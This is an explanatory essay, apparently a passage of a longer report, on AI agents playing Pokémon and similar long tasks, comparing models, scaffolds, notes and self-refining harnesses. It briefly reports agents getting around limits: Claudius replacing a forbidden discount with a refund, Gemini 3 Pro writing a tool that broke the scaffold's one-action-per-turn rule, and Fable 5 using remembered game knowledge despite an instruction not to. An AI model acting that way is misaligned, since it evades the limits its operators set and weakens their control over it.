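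Using a different model for the manager may help with shared blind spots, but it isn't a reliable fix. In Kim and colleagues' tests, managed groups that mixed models did 12.6 points worse on average than groups made up entirely of the strong model. Cursor varied both which model its reviewers ran on and what they could see. Some got the worker's full history, some only the finished work and some only the codebase. Lin reports that no single kind of reviewer caught everything, but that they worked well together.

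Cash could have been useful as a reviewer if it had seen only the requested discount, the item's cost and the customer's past refunds, because a customer's persuasive argument couldn't then have influenced it. For many of these decisions, though, the shop didn't need a second agent. A program could have added up each customer's discounts, free items, credits and optional refunds, and refused anything above a fixed limit. This would have prevented Claudius from replacing a forbidden discount with a refund.

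## In Claude's game runs, was it the notes or the model that improved?

The improvement came mostly from the model. Claude's notes got much better between early 2025 and mid-2026, but each time a newer model was writing and reading them. Good notes saved Claude a lot of steps, but they didn't reliably get it past the boulder puzzles near the end of Pokémon Red. Those puzzles held it up for months, until a model with better vision came along.

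Progress is easier to follow in a game than in a shop because a game has clear milestones. But as in Project Vend, the scaffold changed along with the model, which weakens the evidence. Nobody seems to have published a run of an older Claude model in one of the newer scaffolds.

### How Claude plays Pokémon

David Hershey of Anthropic began streaming Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red in February 2025. He explained in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to understand how Claude handles very long tasks. Pokémon Red is a 1990s children's game in which the player explores towns, caves and buildings, collects eight badges, and then must win a final series of battles.

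At each step, Claude reads its instructions, notes and recent history, and reasons about what to do. It can then press buttons, edit its notes, or pick a spot on the screen for a navigator program to walk the character to. It gets back a new screenshot and text read from the game's memory, such as the character's exact position and the health of its team. In the first version, an overlay also showed which tiles Claude could walk on.

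A playthrough is far too long for the context window, so after a set number of turns, Claude writes a summary and the program deletes the rest of the history. Claude's notes remain in a separate knowledge base. In the early runs, a second model instance, the critic, then checked the knowledge base for contradictions, gaps and outdated entries, and sent Claude its comments.

Viewers often treat this scaffold as constant, but Hershey has changed it repeatedly.

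| Run | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, third run | Short-term and long-term text files that Claude could edit and archive | – |
| Opus 4 | A single ready-made memory file | Freedom to create any number of files |
| Opus 4.5 | Navigation across water, routes that avoid spin and teleport tiles, screenshots that wait until the character stops moving | Some tailored prompts |
| Opus 4.7 | A zoom tool, stored screenshots, longer sequences of button presses | By this run: the critic, visual hints, general advice, and limits on memory files |

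Some of these changes helped with obstacles that had stopped earlier models. Levine, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, quotes Hershey's list of changes for Opus 4.5. Before these changes, the navigator could walk Claude onto a spin tile, which sends the character sliding across the room, and Claude had no way to realise what had happened. No Claude model before Opus 4.5 had got through Team Rocket's hideout, a maze of these tiles, so the scaffold may explain part of that model's success.

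### From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got badly stuck even though it had a knowledge base, a critic and regular summaries. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) reports that Claude spent 78 hours of its second run in Mt. Moon, a fairly simple cave near the start of the game. That is nearly 20,000 steps at Bradshaw's rough estimate of 250 steps an hour. The run ended at 35,000 steps with two badges, after Claude had spent a long time cycling through the same wrong ideas.

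Hershey then gave the same model the new text files. Bradshaw quotes a friend who thought they improved Claude's navigation, but Claude was soon stuck in Mt. Moon again for over a day, and deleted its route notes because it wrongly concluded that it had already got through. Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually reached the area around the gym where players win the fourth badge. The new files may have helped the model stay coherent for longer, but with only one run with them and one without, the difference could also be luck.

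When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it advertised the model's skill with memory files, citing a "Navigation Guide" that Opus 4 had written while playing Pokémon. Viewers of the model's Pokémon stream objected that it had got no further in the game than 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 also had only one memory file on the stream, which it hadn't created, so the stream didn't show the advertised skill very well. Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 reached the same part of the game faster but didn't get past it either.

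Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was the first to get further. Earlier models took plenty of notes but rarely seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 read its notes, and it could usually get back to a place once it had written down the route. It got through Mt. Moon in only about 1,000 steps.

Claude still got stuck for very long periods. Silph Co., an office building with many floors, took about 50,000 steps, more than the entire run up to that point. Claude needed a key card that was lying on the ground, but it was convinced that items on the ground were worthless. Bradshaw's *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), which a friend mostly wrote, describes how Claude rechecked the floors for weeks and dismissed the card when it saw it.

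The next area, the Safari Zone, took only 8,000 steps. Claude searched it systematically and used its notes to track where it had been. It left behind an item it later needed, but used its notes to get back there quickly.

Then Claude spent 112,000 steps in a mansion where switches open and close barriers. It couldn't work out which switch affected which barrier, and it wrote its mistakes into its notes. Notes had worked in the Safari Zone because Claude only had to record places it had visited, but in the mansion it had to infer a rule, and recording wrong inferences didn't help.

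By 230,000 steps, Opus 4.5 had all eight badges and was stuck in Victory Road, the last cave before the final battles. Silph Co. and the mansion account for about 70% of those steps.

### How much was just persistence?

Opus 4.5 kept trying for months, but an agent can pursue the right goal without staying coherent. It can repeat ideas that have already failed until it finds the answer by accident. Claude seems to have gotten out of Silph Co. this way. It ignored the key card for weeks, then picked it up on one trip for no obvious reason.

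Suppose a stuck agent has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the way out at each step. It would need 50,000 steps on average, with about an even chance of getting out within 35,000. So whether its run counts as a failure depends a lot on when the developer ends it. Part of Opus 4.5's lead over 3.7 Sonnet's second run comes from having 230,000 steps instead of 35,000. But Opus 4.5 had already reached Silph Co. after 29,000 steps, so the longer run doesn't explain much of the lead.

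Claude's stalls in Silph Co. and the mansion were long enough to count as breakdowns, even though it recovered from both. A person who kept returning to the same floors for weeks would hardly seem coherent just because they never gave up.

The stall in Victory Road is harder to classify. The player has to push boulders onto switches, and Opus 4.5 apparently couldn't see the switches. If an agent can't see its target, pushing a boulder to every reachable tile is a sensible strategy, so a long search can be coherent. Memory still matters because the agent has to remember which tiles it has tried.

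Persistence can also be a disadvantage. Opus 4.5 circled the fourth gym for about 8,000 steps without noticing a tree it needed to cut down. It then left to do other things and found the tree almost immediately when it returned more than 13,000 steps later.

### How Opus 4.7 finished the game

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Hershey restarted the game with it. The model reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, a small fraction of the steps Opus 4.5 had needed. It solved the first boulder puzzle by trying every available tile, then got stuck on the others for months.

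Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the closely related Pokémon Blue a year earlier, with more help from its scaffold. Bradshaw and his friend say Opus 4.7 wasn't much more intelligent than the two previous models. They think it won because it could see the switches, which it did without the new zoom tool.

A commenter on their post disagrees about why Opus 4.6 failed. The commenter says Opus 4.6 could distinguish the switch tile from the rest of the floor, but usually misidentified it as an item or a decoration. It once wrote down what the switch looked like, and this helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. If this account is right, one good note could partly make up for Opus 4.6's trouble recognising switches, but only while the model kept it.

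Notes helped Opus 4.7 too. According to another commenter, it recorded its solutions to the boulder puzzles well enough to repeat them several times. The stored screenshots helped it correct a mistake about which building was a Pokémon Center, where players heal their team. But on one puzzle it took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though its notes and screenshots both showed a switch in that direction.

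Opus 4.7 may also have been lucky. It threw away the item that teaches a Pokémon to dig its way out of caves. Earlier Claude models had used this move when they got stuck, which reset the puzzles and lost their progress. Viewers disagree about how much this mattered. One thinks Opus 4.7's notes were good enough that digging would have slowed the run but not made it fail.

Bradshaw and his friend don't state how many steps the finished run took. The number would be hard to compare with earlier runs because Opus 4.7 could press more buttons in each step. One commenter suspects that Opus 4.7 pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Opus 4.7 also tended to leave an area when it ran into difficulty, which got it out of some loops but added a lot of walking. For example, it went to fetch a move that lights up a dark tunnel, although the scaffold already showed it where it could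 walk.

The longer button sequences may have helped memory indirectly. Claude could now press the same button several times in one step during battles and conversations, so random fights took up less of its context window. A commenter who followed the run thinks this helped more than the zoom tool did.

### Better notes from a better model

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) compares the notes that two models had written after 14,000 steps of Pokémon. Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town. It wrote down what characters told it, and two of its files held nearly the same facts about caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had ten files, sorted into folders, and had won three badges. One file listed lessons from its own failures, including that a wall was solid along the 20 tiles it had checked. The earlier Sonnet 3.7 had spent hours checking walls like that one.

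The models clearly differed in what they chose to write down. But Opus 4.6 had also seen much more of the game, so it had more worth recording. Sonnet 3.5 could not have written about mazes it never reached. The YC-Bench notes have the same problem.

In 2025, Claude got stuck in Mt. Moon even though a second model instance, the critic, was checking its knowledge base. Opus 4.7 finished the game without a critic. This is weak evidence that improvements in the model made up for losing the critic, though Opus 4.7 might have finished sooner with one.

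The test proposed for YC-Bench, giving one model another's notes, would work here too. Hershey could start Opus 4.5 at the entrance to Victory Road with the puzzle solutions that Opus 4.7 wrote there. If Opus 4.5 still got stuck, the notes would be useful only to a model that can match them to what is on the screen. Several runs with and without the solutions could be compared, since each would be much shorter than a full game.

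### Fable 5 and its two games

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and reported how it did in two games. In Slay the Spire, where the player builds a deck of cards and fights through several acts, memory files improved Fable 5's performance three times more than they improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, using only screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. Anthropic says earlier Claude models struggled with FireRed even with more help.

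The Slay the Spire result compares the same model's play with and without memory files, a comparison missing from the Pokémon runs. But Anthropic's announcement reports only the ratio between the two gains, without scores or the number of runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 has a section on Vending-Bench but none on either game.

The ratio alone doesn't show whether memory made much difference. If Opus 4.8 went from 20 points to 21 with memory and Fable 5 went from 20 to 23, Fable 5 would have gained three times as much. The same would also be true if Opus 4.8 went from 20 to 30 and Fable 5 from 40 to 70.

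Anthropic also says Fable 5 reached the final act three times more often. That could mean 90% of runs against 30%, or 3% against 1%. With few runs, the difference could easily be luck. If both models had a 20% chance of reaching the final act, ten runs each would still produce a gap of two or more runs about 40% of the time.

Stronger models plausibly get more out of memory. Anthropic reports a similar pattern on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% when given a larger budget for compaction. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

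But why would memory become more useful when other aids become unnecessary? A navigator replaces something the model does badly, so it matters less as the model improves. Suppose the navigator is right 99% of the time about where the character can walk. It adds 39 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time by itself, but only two for a model that is right 97%.

Notes depend more on the model's own ability, because the model has to write something useful and later read and follow it. If a weak model writes a useful note 50% of the time, and reads and follows it 30% of the time, its notes help in 15% of the cases where they could. For a strong model that does each 90% of the time, the figure is 81%.

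A model also needs different things to do well in the two games. After a defeat in Slay the Spire, the player starts again on a different route but meets the same cards and enemies, so a lesson from one attempt can help in the next if the files carry over. Anthropic calls the memory persistent but doesn't explain what happened to the files when a new attempt began. FireRed has a fixed map, so a model does better if it can see well and already knows the way.

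Fable 5 almost certainly had notes or summaries in its FireRed run, because a whole playthrough would be too long for one context window and Anthropic doesn't list either among the missing aids. The result therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5 could do without memory.

### Did Fable 5 already know the way?

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu (2026) tried to repeat the FireRed result. Anthropic hadn't published its scaffold, so Hu built a minimal one and had Fable 5 play a Chinese fan translation. On each turn, the model saw one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the program replaced the history with the model's summary of it.

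Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It was on the way to Mt. Moon when the run reached its limit of 2,000 turns. The notes seem to have helped. Early on, Fable 5 learned that it could jump down ledges but had to find gaps to go back up. It wrote this down and never got stuck on a ledge again in that run.

Hu bases the conclusion that finishing the game is now a matter of budget on one run, which covered only the start of the game. Hu's figures also give very different cost estimates. If Fable 5 had completed about 10% of the story, as Hu later estimated, the full game would take about 20,000 turns and $735. If we go by the game's internal clock, which had advanced 19 minutes out of a typical 25 hours, it would take about 158,000 turns and $5,800. Both estimates assume a steady pace, but Opus 4.5 spent 70% of its steps in two buildings.

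Hu read the model's reasoning and found that Fable 5 knew the story in advance. At turn 78, it wrote in its notes that it would need to collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next town. It didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. It also predicted which Pokémon its rival would choose and recognised a minor opponent from his opening line. Hu had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it still recalled the game.

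Hu tried the same setup on Pokémon Crystal, where Fable 5 failed to get past an early route in 763 turns, despite three restarts. Hu thinks this is because the model remembers Crystal in less detail. The model might also have had trouble with Crystal's older, coarser graphics. It was stuck trying to find a gap in a line of ledges, and a general memory of the story wouldn't have helped much with that.

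For a better test, Hu had Fable 5 play a fan-made game from January 2026, which was probably not in its training data. Hu's *The Brave Wanderer* (2026) compares the two runs of 2,000 turns each.

| | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent human playing time | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text written by the model | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |
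| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Note updates | 68 | 66 |
| History summaries | 100 | 99 |

Going by Hu's estimates of human playing time, Fable 5 got between 2.5 and 4.5 times as far in FireRed as in the other game. It updated its notes about equally often in both, but they didn't make up for not knowing the other game's map. At turn 456, it walked past what looked like a Pokémon Center. More than 1,100 turns later, a task required it to go there, but it went back to its base instead. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing in its notes where the building might be.

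In FireRed, Fable 5 could have found a building like that from what it learned in training. An agent that has memorised a walkthrough needs fewer notes. Success in a famous game may therefore make an agent look less dependent on good notes than it would be somewhere unfamiliar, such as a new shop.

Hu admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the fan-made game has a harder opening maze. Fable 5 also had some prior knowledge, since the game starts in a building borrowed from FireRed and the model recalled that the original had doors with passwords. The difference in progress therefore doesn't measure exactly how much the walkthrough helped.

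Hu plans to run FireRed with a rearranged map but the same graphics and rules. Running the original and rearranged games with and without notes would also show how much more the notes matter when the model doesn't know the map. Five 2,000-turn runs of each of the four combinations would cost roughly $1,500 to $2,300 at Hu's prices.

### Claude as a coach

Nobody seems to have published a comparable Pokémon playthrough by a newer Claude model. In September 2026, though, Claude Opus 5 helped another model, Jev, finish Pokémon Red, according to Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026). Jev isn't a language model and can't read the screen. It only chooses from a list of options. Opus 5 read the game log and changed the options or their wording when Jev got stuck.

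Jev finished in under a week, and the developer's record of scaffold changes has 474 entries. Most describe a specific failure, such as Jev crossing the same ladder 124 times in ten minutes, and how it was fixed. The developer and viewers of the stream also contributed ideas. In another developer's first attempt, Jev chose the buttons itself and never left the first town. Jev's win was therefore mostly due to the scaffold, but a stronger model built much of that scaffold.

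## What happens when the scaffold is varied and the model is held fixed in Pokémon?

Better scaffolds mostly reduced the resources a strong model needed to make progress, but a weak model made worse progress with a scaffold that the agent rewrote as it played. Both findings come from tests that ran the same Gemini models in several scaffolds. Gemini's full playthroughs are harder to interpret because a human kept changing the scaffold during play.

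### Repairs in the middle of a game

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, started Gemini Plays Pokémon in 2025 after seeing Claude's stream. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue that May, Yellow Legacy (a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow) on hard mode in August, and Pokémon Crystal in November.

The Blue scaffold gave Gemini a lot of help. It supplied data from the game's memory and a text map of explored areas, and it summarised the history about every 100 actions, according to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*. Gemini could also hand difficult routes to one sub-agent and boulder puzzles to another.

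The first Pokémon Blue run took 813 hours, and a second, after Zhang changed the scaffold, took 406.5, according to GamesRadar's *Google AI is worse at Pokemon than I was*. The model probably changed as well, so the scaffold changes may not account for the whole difference. The project's archived information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), says that interest in Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental prompted the project and that the second run used a later version, Preview 05-06. Zhang also edited the scaffold during the first run, so the 813 hours don't measure any single scaffold.

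From Yellow Legacy onwards, Zhang replaced the specialists he had written with general tools for defining sub-agents, running code and editing a notepad, and Gemini built the rest. *Continual Harness*, by Karten and colleagues including Zhang, treats this as an early form of self-improvement. Its edit counts show that Gemini kept making changes throughout the Yellow Legacy run, mostly to a few navigation and battle components, but they can't show whether the changes helped. For that, the paper relies on Gemini having finished the games.

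Finishing the game is also weak evidence. At the end of Yellow Legacy, Gemini had to beat five trainers in a row. It needed roughly 20 attempts, and kept rewriting its battle sub-agent's instructions between them. An agent that never improved but won each fight 55% of the time would also need about 20 attempts on average, because its chance of winning all five would be about 5% (0.55⁵). The rewriting may well have helped, but repeated attempts alone could have produced the same result.

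### Two models in one scaffold

Zhang also varied the model and held the scaffold fixed, in a race he describes in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. According to Karten and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half the turns and with about 60% fewer tokens than 2.5 Pro.

The biggest gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro came in a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro at first thought the pits were dangerous, but after trying everything else, it stepped into one and cleared the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on false assumptions and spent 16,403 turns before it won the Fog Badge. As far as the paper's account shows, it was slow because it didn't test its beliefs, not because a fact was missing from its history.

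Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro finished the game in 17 days, while 2.5 Pro had only four badges. It gives an estimate of 69 days for 2.5 Pro to finish, which could easily be wrong because the agent's speed depends so much on where it gets stuck.

The race involved only one run per model, and the scaffold was identical only at the start, because each model could write its own tools. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, built a tool that pressed a sequence of buttons in a single turn, which the scaffold's rules were supposed to prevent. So part of the better model's advantage came from improvements it made to its own scaffold.

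### Several scaffolds on one short route

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, tried to make such comparisons fair. They say earlier projects used different games, scaffolds and measures, so nobody could tell whether Gemini 3 Pro finishing a game in 173 hours was a better result than Claude Opus 4.6 reaching Victory Road. Their test is a race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald, with 15 milestones ending at the first gym. They ran it as a competition, which 6 of 22 teams finished, and also tested several models in their own scaffold.

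| Player | Time to finish the route |
|---|---|
| Fastest human | 18 minutes |
| Winning team: a language model wrote programs, which the team then trained into small neural networks | 40 minutes |
| Second team: reinforcement learning, with no language model | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best team with a language model playing in a scaffold | 1 hour 29 minutes |
| Organisers' scaffold, Gemini 3 Flash (mean) | about 2 hours 24 minutes |
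| Organisers' scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes |

These times don't measure coherence very well. The game keeps running while the model thinks, so a slow model loses time even if its decisions are good. The team that finished fifth took 649 actions, against 1,608 for the winner. Sonnet's times also vary more than threefold with the same model and scaffold, which is a reason not to read much into the difference between Zhang's two Blue runs.

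The differences between scaffolds were much larger. Without a scaffold, the models made almost no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Karten and colleagues also tested models in three programming scaffolds: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These agents were often wrong about how far they had got in the game and couldn't stay coherent over thousands of decisions, although the same models succeeded in the organisers' scaffold.

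This is fairly direct evidence that a scaffold can delay breakdown. We can't tell which part of the scaffold matters, because the organisers' version differs from the others in many ways. It has a program that finds routes, a store of discoveries, a route plan for the whole game, and sub-agents for battles and puzzles. Another sub-agent checks whether the main agent has completed an objective before it moves on. That check targets the kind of false assumptions that the programming agents made, so it would have been a good component to remove and test separately.

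The organisers did remove one feature, the agent's ability to look up advice in Pokémon wikis. This sometimes made it play worse, because it found contradictory information or followed advice meant for a different version of the game.

### A scaffold that repairs itself

*Continual Harness* automates Zhang's job. The agent plays as usual, choosing each action from a screenshot, a text map of the nearby tiles, and its current scaffold. After a warm-up period, the program pauses every F steps and calls the same model in a second role, the refiner. The refiner reads the last F steps and looks for signs of trouble, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or an objective that has stalled. It then makes four sets of edits:

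1. It rewrites the system prompt to deal with the problems it found.
2. It creates sub-agents for tasks that keep coming up, and edits or deletes existing ones.
3. It turns successful sequences of actions into reusable skills, and fixes any skill whose code crashed.
4. It adds missing memories, updates old ones, and lowers the priority of memories about places the agent has left.

If H is the scaffold at step t and Δ is the set of edits, the next step uses

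Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ Δ

where ⊕ means "apply the edits". The game continues from exactly where it was. If the agent has walked into the same ledge ten times, for example, the refiner might write a route-finding program that treats ledges as one-way, and the agent could use it on the next step. Methods that restart the game after each edit would have to play all the way back to the ledge first.

Karten and colleagues compared five conditions on Pokémon Red and Emerald.

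| Condition | What the agent starts with | Does the scaffold change during play? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Screenshot, text map, buttons and a general prompt | No |
| Self-refining from scratch | The same as minimal | Yes |
| Inherited and frozen | Sub-agents, skills and memories from an earlier successful run | No |
| Inherited and still updating | The same inherited components | Yes |
| Expert | Hand-built sub-agents, a route finder, battle calculators and a list of objectives | No |

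Each condition had at least three runs. Every button press counts separately, so a tool call that presses A twice and then Down counts as three. Three runs is very few. If the scaffold made no difference, all three runs in one condition would still beat all three in another by chance one time in 20.

The paper reports that the self-refining agents needed far fewer button presses than the minimal ones in both games. They closed more than half of the gap to the expert scaffold without being given any knowledge of the game. Most of the remaining gap was in gyms, where the agent has to handle conversations and long battles.

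### Three models on Emerald

The Emerald test has 31 milestones and ends at the third of the game's eight gyms. Each run lasted up to 24 hours. The figures below are medians.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Self-refining scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% of milestones for $215 | 100% for $130 from scratch, and 96–100% for $110–$140 with an inherited scaffold |
| Gemini Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 with an inherited, updating scaffold (other versions varied more) |
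| Gemini Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3–13% at a similar or higher cost |

Pro's gain was almost entirely lower cost, because its agents had hardly broken down even with the minimal scaffold. A longer game might have shown whether refinement also delays breakdown.

Flash gained about one milestone for another $12. With so few runs and so much variation, the gain could easily be luck. Flash-Lite fell from about six milestones to between one and four, so the additions that helped Pro seem to have hurt Flash-Lite.

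The model mattered far more than the scaffold for progress on this route. Replacing Flash-Lite with Pro in the minimal scaffold added 78 percentage points, while replacing Pro's minimal scaffold with a self-refining one added two.

Pro's 98% also casts doubt on the claim in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that an agent needs modules for perception, memory, planning and action to make any progress. The minimal scaffold had no memory store, planner or sub-agents. But it did have the text map, which compensates for these models' poor judgment of positions from screenshots. If the map explains most of the difference between almost no progress and 98%, it did more for Pro's progress than all of the later refinement. Running Pro without the map would test this.

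### Which parts did the work?

In their "Harness Ablations" appendix, Karten and colleagues mostly studied logs to see which components the agents used, rather than removing the prompt, sub-agents, skills or memory one at a time. Logs can show that a component did nothing because the agent never used it, but they're weaker evidence that a component helped.

The paper's best evidence concerns navigation skills, the programs that agents call to find routes. At first these routes were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there. These figures cover only the top 10% of navigation skills, so they show how good the best ones became, not how good a typical one was. The agents called navigation skills hundreds of times in a 24-hour run, while agents in the minimal scaffold had none to call.

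The paper concludes that the skill library alone accounts for most of the difference between the minimal and self-refining scaffolds. I think that's plausible for button presses, because the saving was largest where the agent was walking and the pattern reversed inside gyms. Adding one good route finder to the minimal scaffold would be a simple test. If the agent then needed about as few presses as it did with the self-refining scaffold, the other components would have contributed little.

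Agents never used most of the skills they wrote. They relied on a few that the refiner repaired repeatedly, and repairing skills seems to have been more useful than writing new ones.

Sub-agents probably also saved money, because their prompts were about a tenth as long as the main agent's. The main agent usually returned to its earlier objective after a sub-agent finished. Karten and colleagues infer that the scaffold accounts for most of the performance over long runs. This is hard to reconcile with their own Emerald results, where Pro got almost to the end with hardly any scaffold.

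Judging by the logs, memory contributed least. The agent could always see the titles of its memories and could open an entry to read the rest, but it never consulted most of them. Agents that started from scratch wrote many entries and rarely went back to them, much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with its scratchpad in Vending-Bench.

Agents with inherited memories did open them in difficult places, such as Mt. Moon in Red and a gym in Emerald. The paper's explanation is that a store becomes useful once it is mature and inherited. A simpler explanation is that notes from an earlier run describe what lies ahead, while an agent's own notes are mostly about places it has already passed. Inherited memories therefore work like a walkthrough, and an agent would have less use for them in a task it couldn't replay, such as running a shop for a year.

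Low use doesn't prove the memories were useless, either. The agent would get what it needed from a title like "Mt. Moon exit is in the east" without opening the entry. The testers could check this by hiding the titles in some runs.

### The paper disagrees with itself about Red

The main text and appendix of *Continual Harness* refer to the same chart but give opposite results for the agents that inherited a scaffold on Red and kept updating it. The main text reports that they were more efficient at every milestone than the agents that started from scratch. The appendix reports that they fell behind those agents and then behind the minimal ones.

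The main text uses this result to argue that refinement builds up from one run to the next. If the appendix is right, the result on Red is instead evidence that further editing can undo earlier gains.

According to the appendix, the decline began around step 213, when new sub-agents started to replace the inherited ones. Inherited sub-agents received every sub-agent call when the scaffold was frozen, but only 6.4% when it continued to be updated, and in that case the agent made only a handful of calls in total. The new sub-agents hadn't gone through the repeated failures and repairs that had improved the old ones. On Emerald, the agents kept using their inherited sub-agents, and the inherited scaffold remained effective.

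That account makes sense, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The agents may have played worse because they abandoned good sub-agents, or they may have got stuck for some other reason and then tried new ones. Until somebody corrects the paper, its Red results can't support a claim that updating an inherited scaffold helps or hurts.

A later system, *Prime Agent* (2026), adopts the same design with added safeguards. It keeps every version of the scaffold, records the reason for each edit and its intended effect, and can restore an earlier version. It also does not change the base prompt. These safeguards could have rescued the Red agents, but only if the agents or the program had noticed that the new sub-agents were worse.

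### Puzzle games with unknown rules

In mid-2026, Karten and colleagues tried their scaffold on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover each game's rules. They compared it with Hermes, the open-source scaffold from the MerchantBench study, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model in both.

| | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20.54% | 8.25% |
| Total cost | $774 | $5,674 |
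| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to a human | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |

Continual Harness won despite completing fewer levels because the score rewards completing levels in few actions. Again, the gain was in efficiency rather than progress.

Part of the gap comes from different stopping rules. Continual Harness ended a game when the agent used more than five times as many actions on a level as a human would, so its average excluded very slow completions. Hermes could continue for 10,000 actions, at greater cost. The rule doesn't obviously explain the difference in scores, because ending a game early gives up any points from later levels. Each agent also played each game only once.

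The logs support the idea that reusable skills save effort. In Continual Harness, 62% of the actions came from saved skills. Hermes can save skills too, but the model used 86% of its tool calls to run code and only 0.07% to save skills or memories. The model kept writing similar puzzle solvers from scratch. It needed something to make it save and reuse skills, as well as a place to store them.

Karten and colleagues also added a confidence score to each memory, from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule the agent had confirmed repeatedly. They hoped this would keep weakly supported beliefs from dominating later decisions. They didn't test the scores separately, and they still list misleading evidence as a problem.

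### How good does the model have to be?

Karten and colleagues called long tasks of this kind "a harness problem, not a model-scale problem" when they announced *Continual Harness* online. Flash-Lite's results contradict this, and the paper itself says the method doesn't work below a minimum level of model ability.

Such a minimum can arise because edits can do harm as well as good. Suppose a good edit saves the agent 100 button presses and a bad one costs it 200. If a share q of the edits are good, the average edit saves

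100q − 200(1 − q)

presses, which is positive only if q is above two-thirds. A model that writes good edits 80% of the time gains 40 presses per edit, and one that manages 50% loses 50. The weaker model would do better with no refiner at all.

A weak model could also fail because it can't use good components, even ones it didn't write. Flash-Lite did worse with the inherited scaffolds too, but Karten and colleagues don't say which model wrote them. If Pro wrote them, Flash-Lite's main problem was using the scaffold, but if Flash-Lite wrote them, the components may have been bad. Giving Flash-Lite a frozen scaffold built by Pro would settle this and would cost only about $11 a run.

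*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result in programming, using an agent that writes its own tools as it solves software problems. The agent did very well with Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model, did 68.2% worse when it used this method to improve itself.

Training can move a model past the minimum. In Pokémon Red, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 didn't get beyond its starting milestone before this training. Karten and colleagues then trained it repeatedly on its own play in the self-refining scaffold, with a stronger Gemini model correcting the weak stretches. Gemma began to advance, both from the start of the game and from later saved positions. Because the model and the scaffold changed together, the result doesn't show the scaffold's effect alone. Two Qwen 3.5 models that skipped the first stage of training could call the scaffold's tools correctly but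 never left the starting area.

### Is help from the scaffold cheating?

People who follow these games disagree about whether help from the scaffold makes them poor tests of the model. In 2025, Gemini had got further after about 68,000 actions than Claude had after 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* warns against concluding that Gemini was the better player. Both models were bad at reading the screen, but Gemini had text labels and a text map that made up for it. Zhang was also still adjusting the scaffold during the run. He denied that this was cheating, because the project was still in development. That's a reasonable defence for an experiment, but the comparison with Claude was still unfair.

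There is a good case for giving models help, because companies deploy them with tools and testing an agent that can't see walls reveals little about its planning. Models that get help with vision also still have to play the game themselves. *Research Notes* describes an attempt to run Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red in Hershey's basic scaffold. Colouring the impassable tiles red reduced the errors, but Claude and Gemini still sometimes mistook open ground for a building and walked up and down looking for the door.

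The opposing argument is that help has no natural limit. With a complete list of moves, almost any model could finish the game, and we would learn nothing about the model. Driving tests and job interviews also allow people much less help than they'll have later, because the examiner wants to know what the person can do. Hershey told Engadget that Claude might beat the game after gaining just a few small skills, which would make the benchmark less interesting.

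I think a scaffold's effect on the gap between models depends on the kind of help it gives. A list of moves replaces the model's judgement, so it hides differences between models. Tools that the model has to build or use well can widen those differences. On Emerald, Pro led Flash-Lite by 78 percentage points in the minimal scaffold, and by at least 87 when both built their own scaffolds from scratch.

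## Can stored notes cause a breakdown?

Stored notes can turn a brief mistake into a stall that lasts hours or days. In controlled tests, agents that stored everything they did sometimes performed worse than agents that stored nothing new. In the best-documented stalls, however, the note was only one of several causes, and the agent eventually resumed work.

### From a guess to a fact

A false note usually does its damage in four steps:

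1. The agent draws a false conclusion from unclear evidence.
2. It writes down the conclusion but leaves out the evidence and any doubts.
3. It later reads the note as an established fact.
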